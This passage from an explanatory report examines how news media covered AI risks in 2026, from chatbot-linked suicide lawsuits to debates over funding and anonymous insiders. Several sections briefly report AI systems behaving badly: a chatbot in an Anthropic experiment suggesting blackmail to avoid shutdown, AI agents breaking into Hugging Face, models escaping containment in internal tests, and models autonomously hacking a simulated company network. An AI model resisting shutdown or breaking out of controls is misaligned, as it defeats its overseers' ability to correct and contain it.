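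Everyday harms are also often left unexplained. *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, Betts's master's research at Victoria University of Wellington, analysed 246 New Zealand news articles from 2025 and included interviews with eight journalists. In 42.6% of the references to a risk, the journalist neither defined nor explained it. Another 28.7% only defined the risk, and the remaining 28.7% gave some explanation of how the harm comes about. For example, an article might say that an algorithm "may be biased" without explaining that a hiring system trained on a firm's past decisions can learn to repeat the firm's past prejudices.

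The journalists told Betts that they tried to keep their stories simple and explained how the AI worked only when the story depended on it. Most covered AI only when it came up on another beat. Those who knew more about AI recognised risks that their sources hadn't raised, which matters because a company selling a system has little reason to mention them.

Several reporters said they distrusted companies' claims, but they still printed some misleading figures. One, who had reported a system's accuracy as 92%, told Betts, "I had no reason not to believe them." He should also have asked how many of the people it accused had done nothing wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system checks 1,000 benefit claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. It catches 40 of those and wrongly flags 70 of the 950 honest claimants. It has judged 40 + 880 = 920 claims correctly, so it is 92% accurate, but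 70 of the 110 people it accuses are innocent.

### Interviewing a bereaved family

Reporters can usually find someone to interview about an everyday harm. Garcia spoke to *CBS Mornings* in October 2024, soon after she filed her lawsuit over the death of her son Sewell. She said he had lost interest in things he loved, such as fishing and hiking. She said she learned after his death that he had been in a romantic and sexual exchange with a chatbot, and that she hadn't known a chatbot could seem so human. She described his last messages to it and what she thought was in his mind when he died.

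Garcia was the best possible witness to the change in her son. But a reporter needs the full chat logs, including any messages that don't help her case, to know what the chatbot produced. Her account of his reasons may well be right, but she inferred it, and an interviewer can't test it by asking her again.

Journalists have to put other questions to the company, such as why a 14-year-old could hold that kind of conversation at all. Character.AI called the death tragic and pointed to its protections against sexual content and self-harm. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The ban shows that children's access had been a product decision the company could reverse.

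It doesn't show that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. *The New York Times* reported that a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder that year. The chatbot may have made his distress worse, or he may have turned to it because he was already distressed, or both. Nobody can observe what would have happened to him without it. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, so a jury won't decide it.

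A story like this also can't show how common such deaths are. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, but that counts only families who sued. Suppose chatbots have a billion users, who die by suicide at about the world average of nine per 100,000 a year. Then 90,000 users would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, 900 more would die each year, but no collection of family interviews could detect an increase or decrease of that size. Researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or look for a change after an event such as Character.AI's ban.

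Many of these stories now begin with a lawsuit, and the family's lawyers decide what reporters see first. In October 2026, the American legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Its press release opens with a bereaved parent's protest that OpenAI may talk to children while "I can no longer talk to mine." The line is heartbreaking, and it is also a legal argument about who should have access to a child. A court complaint is one side's account, but a detailed one contains specific claims for the company to answer. The suit in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* alleges that the chatbot's design was to blame for a daughter's death, so a reporter can ask OpenAI what design choices it made and why.

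Adults are also among the dead. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, is about Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. His former partner wanted everyone to know what had happened. Coverage that features only teenagers could leave readers thinking that age limits would solve the problem.

### Reporting a suicide safely

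News about suicide can do harm. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled the research in 2020 and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. In guidance revised in 2023, the World Health Organization therefore advises journalists not to describe the method or place, give details of a suicide note, or reduce a death to a single cause. It also advises them to take care with bereaved relatives, who are vulnerable themselves, and to tell readers where to find help, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain. Under the Editors' Code, which most British newspapers follow, journalists should avoid excessive detail about the method, but they keep the right to report legal proceedings.

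Chatbot cases make these rules harder to follow because a last conversation with a chatbot resembles a suicide note but is also the main evidence against the company. If a chatbot gave someone instructions, the public needs to know, and a reporter can say so without printing the instructions.

The advice against naming a single cause conflicts with the story that many families want to tell. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* handles this reasonably well by attributing to the lawsuits the claim that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm. The headline on Cole's article says that a man died by suicide "after talking to ChatGPT". The order of events is accurate, but many readers will take "after" to mean "because of".

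### Karen Hao's water figure

Everyday harms are easier to check than forecasts, so mistakes about them are easier to find. The Intercept (2026) presented Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical book about OpenAI, as an account of AI's "human and environmental cost". Hao wrote that Google's planned data centre in Cerrillos, a district of greater Santiago in Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents.

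A rough check would have exposed the mistake, since a thousand times 88,000 people is 88 million, more than four times the population of Chile. In November 2025 the blogger Andy Masley pointed out that the comparison was wrong, and the error was traced to a confusion of units in the local water data. A cubic metre contains 1,000 litres, so reading cubic metres as litres makes the residents' consumption look 1,000 times too small. Hao looked into it, acknowledged the error and published a correction in December.

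With the units corrected, Hao's comparison suggests that a data centre might use about as much water as the residents. Masley thought the true figure was nearer a fifth of their use. Either amount could matter in a region with a long drought, and a reporter could have built a good story on it. But "1,000 times" was the memorable part of the passage. A reader who later learns that it was wrong may also distrust Hao's reporting on unrelated subjects, such as the workers who label data for AI companies. The mistake also gave an excellent example to anyone who already thought complaints about data centres were exaggerated.

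Hao and the New Zealand journalist with the 92% figure each received a number from an organisation that seemed well informed. Both numbers looked plausible until someone worked out how many people they represented.

### Lennard's charge of distraction

Critics have argued for years that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms like these. Hanna and Bender made this argument in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, published in *Scientific American* in 2023. The same year, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their plea to dispute it.

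The argument became prominent again after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Lennard (2026) made it in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had joined the calls for a slowdown. She declined to guess whether they were sincere, but wrote that either way, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She found the timing suspicious because Americans of different parties had begun to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms.

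Ten days later, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) cited a CNN story about an American military analyst who had used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot reportedly invented parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to support boarding the ship before officials noticed the error. Branko Marcetic, the article's writer, took this as proof that people were too fixated on a future superintelligence to see the danger of flawed software in use today. But he also pointed out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. His best example of a present danger is therefore also a possible route to catastrophe, which makes it harder to argue that attention to one comes at the expense of the other.

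Critics differ over whose attention is at stake. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who was thinking of newsrooms that chase clicks. She noted that most people in the technology industry needn't worry about an algorithm turning them down for a loan. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) accuses the industry of using talk of extinction to misdirect both its opponents and regulators. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, who said in May that companies were telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental damage and exploited labour. Each version of the argument needs its own evidence, because the public could keep worrying about everyday harm even if an editor or a senator stopped working on it.

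### What 10,800 people made of the headlines

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, a second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

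Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. In the February experiment they rated how far AI would cause or be capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

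| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
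| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *P* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the *P* values upwards.

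If extinction talk distracted people, ratings for immediate harm should fall. Six of the seven rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh, the perceived impact of immediate harms in May, fell by 0.42 points and just missed significance, but the fall didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The published June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the true effect in June could range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, though a very small one is still possible.

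The May experiment differed from the June one in two ways that might matter. Half of its participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each type, whereas in June everyone rated every statement. Someone who rates extinction and biased algorithms on the same page may be less likely to let one overshadow the other.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they took "significant" to mean significant for people like themselves.

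These experiments are good evidence that, at least in the short run, reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about biased software. But participants read five short items once and answered immediately. Nobody has shown that months of coverage like that of September 2026 would have the same result, or that an hour-long interview with a frightened scientist affects people the way a headline does.

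### News space and lawmakers' time

People can worry about catastrophic and everyday AI harms at the same time, but stories about them still compete for the top of the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that talk of catastrophe simply distracts individuals from everyday harms, but notes that the results don't show whether it affects news agendas, funding or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible.

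The content analyses are mild evidence against the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe pushes everyday harms out of the news. Extinction appeared in 7% of the articles on AI's harms, while jobs, politics and the economy appeared in half, so it can hardly have crowded out much. Articles on specific scams and articles on vague threats also both multiplied after ChatGPT's launch, so they weren't competing for a fixed amount of space. However, this evidence is dated, because the coverage examined in both 2025 studies ends almost two years before Coxon resigned.

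Later events allow a better test. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on from extinction and was using AI to plan birthday parties. Six months later, extinction was widely discussed again. If coverage of extinction pushes out coverage of everyday harms, stories about wrongful arrests and chatbot deaths should have become scarcer or less prominent after 8 September. Some still ran, including Cole's article about Austin Gordon, which 404 Media published on 9 September while other reporters were covering Coxon. But 404 Media specialises in such stories, so the test would have to cover general newspapers and evening bulletins.

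The critics have a stronger case about lawmakers, whose time is scarce. Their best example is probably the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It concentrated on the most advanced models, and more than 100 organisations and experts complained in an open letter that it had excluded the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Because a summit has a limited guest list, inviting someone worried about extinction can mean leaving someone else out.

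One law can address both everyday and catastrophic AI harms. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI in hiring and in decisions about public benefits, and it also sets rules for the most capable general models. But the Act doesn't show how much time negotiators took from one kind of harm to spend on the other. To measure any such shift, researchers could compare how many hearings, investigators and enforcement actions each kind of harm received before and after September 2026.

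Lennard's claim about convenience could be true even if those comparisons showed no distraction. A chief executive may prefer a question about superintelligence to one about a lawsuit, because nobody can yet show that his answer about superintelligence is wrong. But the interviewer still decides whether to ask about the lawsuit.

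## Why do critics say that reporting on AI danger misleads?

Lennard thinks talk of extinction suits AI companies. Other critics blame donors who want those companies stopped, or complain that the warnings come without evidence. Researchers who have measured AI coverage mostly find it too friendly to the industry.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, coined the term "doom trolling" in an essay for *The New York Times*. He accuses AI companies of choosing to "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless", according to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’ and why are AI leaders leaning so heavily into*. Chongwei Chen, who runs the software company DataNumen, told Moneywise he had seen executives call their safety posts "investor catnip". He also thinks the warnings attract idealistic recruits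 and lead regulators to write rules that only large companies can follow.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for the British magazine *Prospect*, Philip Ball accuses the technology industry of imposing the extinction story on everyone else. He thinks its companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which leaves journalists unable to question them. His example is the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, when Geoffrey Hinton told the presenter Victoria Derbyshire that Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10% was "not unreasonable". She replied, "Wow. Oh my god," when she could have asked what the estimate was based on.

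In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon meant what they said, but argues that even sincere warnings can shift blame from a company to its software. An outside report that OpenAI commissioned on the break-in at Hugging Face described the AI agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" working on "R&D projects". Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at Nottingham University, told Ball that this language did not present the corporation as the principal investigator, with ethical norms to follow.

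Marketing is a poor explanation for warnings that cost the speaker money. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, despite its mocking headline, reported that Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic equity. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take those shares away. These sacrifices are good evidence that the speakers are sincere, but people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

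Hubinger embarrassed Anthropic while continuing to work there. Within hours of Coxon's resignation, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for marketing staff, describes the colleagues who agreed with Coxon as a bigger communications problem for Anthropic than Coxon himself.

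The companies did not invent the extinction story either. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded his institute in 2000. Some of the industry is now paying to fight the story. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs (American campaign groups that can raise unlimited money) that attack AI-safety advocates as "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, these groups say that the regulation the advocates want would favour Anthropic. So a warning could help one company while hurting another.

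Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates aren't warning about AI in order to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates were too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much.

Newport's criticism is stronger against chief executives than against employees who resign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to the resignation by saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He then published a plan to keep building, as paddo (2026) points out in the software blog post *I Agree With Jacob*. Amodei could reply, as Coxon explained to Anderson Cooper, that a company that stops alone leaves the work to less careful rivals. That may be true, but any company that wanted to continue could make the same argument. Newport's charge would apply even if the danger were real, and it would then be more serious.

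### Who pays for the warnings?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, thinks reporters rarely explain where warnings about AI come from. Her Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, describes two overlapping movements. Rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, want to improve how people reason. Effective altruists want charity to do as much good as possible, and many of them concluded that reducing even a small chance of extinction is worth a lot of money. By her account, three donors made hundreds of organisations possible: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022 and who later went to prison for fraud.

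Ball thinks the industry imposed the story on the public, but she thinks a movement with rich donors did, and that the movement also influenced the industry. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing in 2024 that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the dates fit her account better than Ball's.

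Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work, but she doesn't want them to denounce every warning.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political site Talking Points Memo, tried to find out whether the danger from AI was real. A friend sent him a report by RAND, a think tank with close ties to the US government. He thought its proposals were sensible, especially the idea that public institutions should oversee AI. But its footnotes overwhelmingly cited Bostrom, Yudkowsky, a few like-minded writers and the institutes around them, according to Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. Marshall distrusts these people's values and reasoning. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says he doesn't know who can describe them reliably.

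AI Impacts' 2023 survey went to researchers who had published in leading AI venues, whatever movement they belonged to, and found concern even among those who had thought little about the danger. Marshall might object that Moskovitz's main philanthropy, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, paid for it. A donor can't choose the answers of thousands of researchers but could influence the questions, so it matters that AI Impacts published them and that a critic like Thomas Dietterich could read them and object. Knowing who paid gives a reader good reason to check how the survey was done, but doesn't show that the result is wrong.

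### Sponsored videos and funded reporters

In spring 2026, a group of online creators finished the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley. The programme required 60% of their output during those weeks to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation at work or the risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. Paying creators can bring campaigners a much larger audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator.

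Some organisations are open about this. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* that its work would include "strategic influencer collaborations" and "targeted print and media placements". But someone who comes across a video months later probably hasn't read the announcement. American consumer rules require creators to disclose payment for promoting a product, but they fit a fellowship about a public issue less well. The simplest remedy is for the creator to name the funder in the video.

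Funding doesn't always determine a creator's opinion. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, but Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Creators also have reasons to exaggerate even without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

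Critics also object to fellowships for professional reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs the best-known one, which helps pay for journalists to cover AI in established newsrooms. Tarbell's funders have included Moskovitz's philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. A donor who worries about extinction can increase the number of reporters covering it without seeing a draft, and other subjects may get fewer as a result. Tarbell responds that its donors have no say over coverage, and the newsroom's own editors assign and edit the stories.

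Editorial independence of this kind is standard in non-profit journalism. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, requires members to keep donors out of editorial decisions and to name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. Such rules can stop a donor from changing a story, but reporters might still avoid subjects that could upset a donor. A good test would be whether funded reporters investigate Anthropic as hard as its rivals, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in the company.

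AI companies also pay news organisations. *The Washington Post* disclosed in its article about the Berkeley fellowship that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Readers of a story about OpenAI's opponents should know about the partnership, though it doesn't make the story's figures wrong.

### Who arranged Coxon's interviews?

On 24 September 2026, Pirate Wires, an American site about technology and politics, alleged in a post on X that DEY, a public-relations firm with many prominent AI-safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. The post, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, cites unnamed sources. One source "who had direct knowledge" said that DEY had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires also reported that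 Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation.

This remains an allegation by anonymous sources. Even if DEY booked interviews, the timing matters. A person whose post reaches 100 million people within days might reasonably hire help with the calls, and an earlier denial could have been true when he made it. The claim about Soares would be more significant, because it suggests that someone knew beforehand when Coxon would resign. If Coxon was working with DEY when he denied it, audiences would have reason to doubt his candour, but no new reason to doubt Hubinger's statement that Anthropic lacked a plan.

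Weiss-Blatt's questions apply to Pirate Wires too. Its founder, Mike Solana, has worked for Founders Fund, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation set up by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He attributes this to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, but calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a committed "doomer" before he joined an AI company, and that he timed his exit with an activist network's support. He also says Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

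A scholarship doesn't prove that anyone planned a media campaign. But if Coxon was already worried about extinction when he entered the industry, his resignation is weaker evidence that something he saw there alarmed him. An interviewer could have asked him when he first became worried.

Hidden publicity may exist on the other side of the debate as well. Tom's Hardware reported on Acutus, a news site that sent a press inquiry from a "Michael Chen", but the recipient could find no record of him. A detection tool flagged the email as AI-generated, and the site's code included a system for interviewing people automatically. The evidence connecting Acutus to OpenAI is weaker. People had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of that activity came from the president of a public-relations firm. One of the firm's clients is a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded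 Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC aligned with OpenAI. These links justify further reporting, but they don't show that OpenAI knew about the site.

### "Zero evidence"

Karl Bode, an American technology journalist, thinks the extinction story should never have received such coverage. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026), he calls it a "completely unsubstantiated claim" by people without the experience or credentials to make it. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he complained that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence", and that four months at Anthropic was too short a time to learn much.

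Ball makes a similar complaint about evidence. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could happen, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it? That's all you've got?" A politer version would have been useful, because Coxon would have had to describe the many steps between breaking into a website and killing everyone.

Bode's attack on Coxon's competence is weak. Coxon had specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Even Goertzel, who dislikes Coxon's campaign, notes his silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and says he "knows what he's doing". That background qualifies Coxon to say how quickly models are improving, but gives him much less authority on how armies, hospitals or power companies would respond to a hostile AI. Bode is right that AI researchers aren't historians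 or sociologists. Bode also wanted journalists to ask how Coxon had voted, after Coxon praised Trump's dealmaking on Fox News. The answer might help viewers judge Coxon's politics, but it is irrelevant to what AI systems can do.

Bode also argues against a claim that Coxon's best-known posts don't make. He describes the fear as software gaining "full human-level awareness" and then killing everyone, but Coxon wrote about "self-improving superintelligence", which concerns what a system can do, whether or not it is conscious.

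Evidence supports some of the claims behind the warnings, including the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published further evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had set the two OpenAI models to attack a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Both succeeded without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

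The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The table shows which claims the incidents and the test support.

| Claim | Incidents in summer 2026 | UK test in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models can break into computer systems without step-by-step human help | Supported | Supported, for a network with no active defenders |
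| AI companies can fail to contain or supervise their models | Supported | Not tested |
| Models are getting better at hacking quickly | Weak support | Supported, since the earlier model failed |
| A model could stop people from shutting it down | Not shown | Not tested |
| AI is conscious or hates people | Not shown | Not tested |
| The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% | Not shown | Not shown |

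Ball reports that Melanie Mitchell, one of the sceptics in the Munk Debate, told readers that before the incident OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On this account, people could have switched the system off at any time if they had been watching. That makes the incident look more like a company's carelessness and less like an AI beyond human control. But carelessness is also a reason to worry, because a more capable system might escape through the same kind of mistake.

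Bode concedes part of this. He calls fears about the speed and scale of automated hacking "broadly authentic" and thinks criminals could use AI agents to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid. "Zero evidence" is therefore too strong a claim about AI danger in general. It is closer to the truth about Coxon's date, since nothing in the table shows that AI could kill everyone by 2030. A reporter who cites the hacking tests should not treat them as evidence for the missing steps between hacking and human extinction.

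### Too gloomy, or too trusting?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at Oxford, has nearly the opposite complaint to Bode's. He told Straight Arrow, for its article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, that reporters tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny. He said they focus on big releases and underestimate the effects the technology already has. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told the outlet that reporters rarely check later whether a product worked.

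Older research, which Rasmus Nielsen reviews in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, supports Simon. In a 2018 study led by J. Scott Brennen, nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found that technology news in Canada was mostly optimistic, with very few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 studies, most of which reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

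Weiss-Blatt cites different evidence, an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% weren't necessarily frightening, since a headline can be neutral. But the low share of positive headlines suggests that the tone changed after ChatGPT's launch, which came too late for most of the studies in Nielsen's review to cover. Headlines are also often more dramatic than the articles under them.

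The larger count by Allaham and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Their software found mentions of a negative effect of AI in about 38% of the articles they could read. Most coverage mentioned no harm, but more than a third is a large share for a technology that companies were promoting heavily.

Readers can also get a gloomier impression than the average article would give them. A *Guardian* writer said in 2023 that his piece on the worst AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its counterpart on the best ones. Suppose a newspaper publishes eight cheerful product stories and two frightening ones, and each frightening story gets five times as many readers as each cheerful one. The frightening stories make up only 20% of the articles but about 56% of the readings. A researcher who counted only articles would therefore call the coverage optimistic, even though most of what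 people read was frightening.

The two complaints can also apply to different outlets, or to different pages of one newspaper. A business reporter might repeat a company's sales forecast on the same day that a colleague repeats a former employee's forecast of extinction. Ball criticises journalists for accepting both Hubinger's number and the prediction by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

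A single film can have both faults. Weiss-Blatt collected reviews of *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary in which the director, Daniel Roher, interviews people who fear AI and people who want to speed up its development. Several reviewers thought he was too easy on both groups. One complained that the first half was like "an overlong advertisement for the technology", although much of that half was about catastrophe.

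Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* suggested to Straight Arrow that journalists should focus on what AI can do now rather than on hypotheticals. This would prevent a lot of hype, but it could also delay coverage of real developments. In April 2026, a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December, two models had beaten its hardest network. A reporter who dismissed the second result as hypothetical in April would have had less than eight months to prepare readers for it.

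### Insiders without names

Hubinger gave his warning under his own name, so reporters could find out what he worked on and ask Anthropic about it. Many insiders don't want to risk being named. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the more powerful models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

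If this is accurate, the public needs to know it, but employees who reveal it may lose their jobs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies also sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee. Anonymity lets journalists publish what these sources know, but it prevents readers from judging them.

The word "many" is a particular problem because readers can't tell from it whether a view is rare or common. If 5% of a company's 5,000 employees think its best model is too dangerous to release, that is 250 people. A reporter who spoke to 20 of them could honestly write that many employees were afraid, although 95% of the staff disagreed. The same sentence would be true if 80% were afraid. Axios's readers could judge the claim much better if they knew roughly how many people had spoken to its reporters, and whether those people worked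 on the models or had only heard about them.

It also helps to separate what insiders believe from what they have seen. The Associated Press lets its reporters use anonymous sources only for information, not for opinion or speculation. "The model got past its controls in a test" is information that a second source or a document could confirm, while "the model can't be made safe" is a judgement that is hard to weigh without knowing who made it.

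The companies' responses gave some on-the-record evidence. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. These statements make the report more believable, because a company without such worries would have less reason to talk about holding back. They don't show what happened in the tests, but reporters can ask both companies to publish the results.

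Pirate Wires' story about Coxon's publicist also relied on unnamed sources. People who believe the anonymous employees because they already fear AI, but reject the anonymous sources about Coxon because they like him, are judging both stories by whether they agree with the conclusions. Documents would settle more than another unnamed source in both cases. The employees' claims could be checked against a test report from the companies, and the claims about Coxon against an email showing when DEY began its work.

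## How far does the wider public distrust this reporting?

Critics like Karl Bode and Philip Ball explain why someone might distrust news about AI danger, but their essays can't show how many people agree with them. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI many times in 2026 but rarely asked whether they believe news about its dangers. Most figures that seem to answer that question measure something else.

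### Three kinds of distrust

Someone can distrust news in general, news that AI helped to make, or news about AI. A reader might trust her newspaper on elections but think its AI stories are hype. Another might refuse to read an article a chatbot wrote because he believes the warnings about AI.

The table below uses a Gallup poll and a survey by the communications firm Proof Strategies, which Government Technology reported, for trust in news generally. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) and a poll by the research company Morning Consult, from Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), cover news made with AI. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from the media-monitoring firm CARMA, comes closest to measuring trust in news about AI.

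| Attitude | Poll | What people had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in general | Gallup, September 2025, about 1,000 US adults | How much they trust the mass media to report "fully, accurately and fairly" | 28% a great deal or a fair amount |
| News in general | Proof Strategies, November 2025, 1,501 US adults | Whether they trust information from each source | Local TV 51%, national newspapers 39% |
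| News made with AI | Reuters Institute, June–July 2025, about 2,000 people in each of six countries | How comfortable they are with news made in different ways | 12% if AI makes all of it, 62% if humans do |
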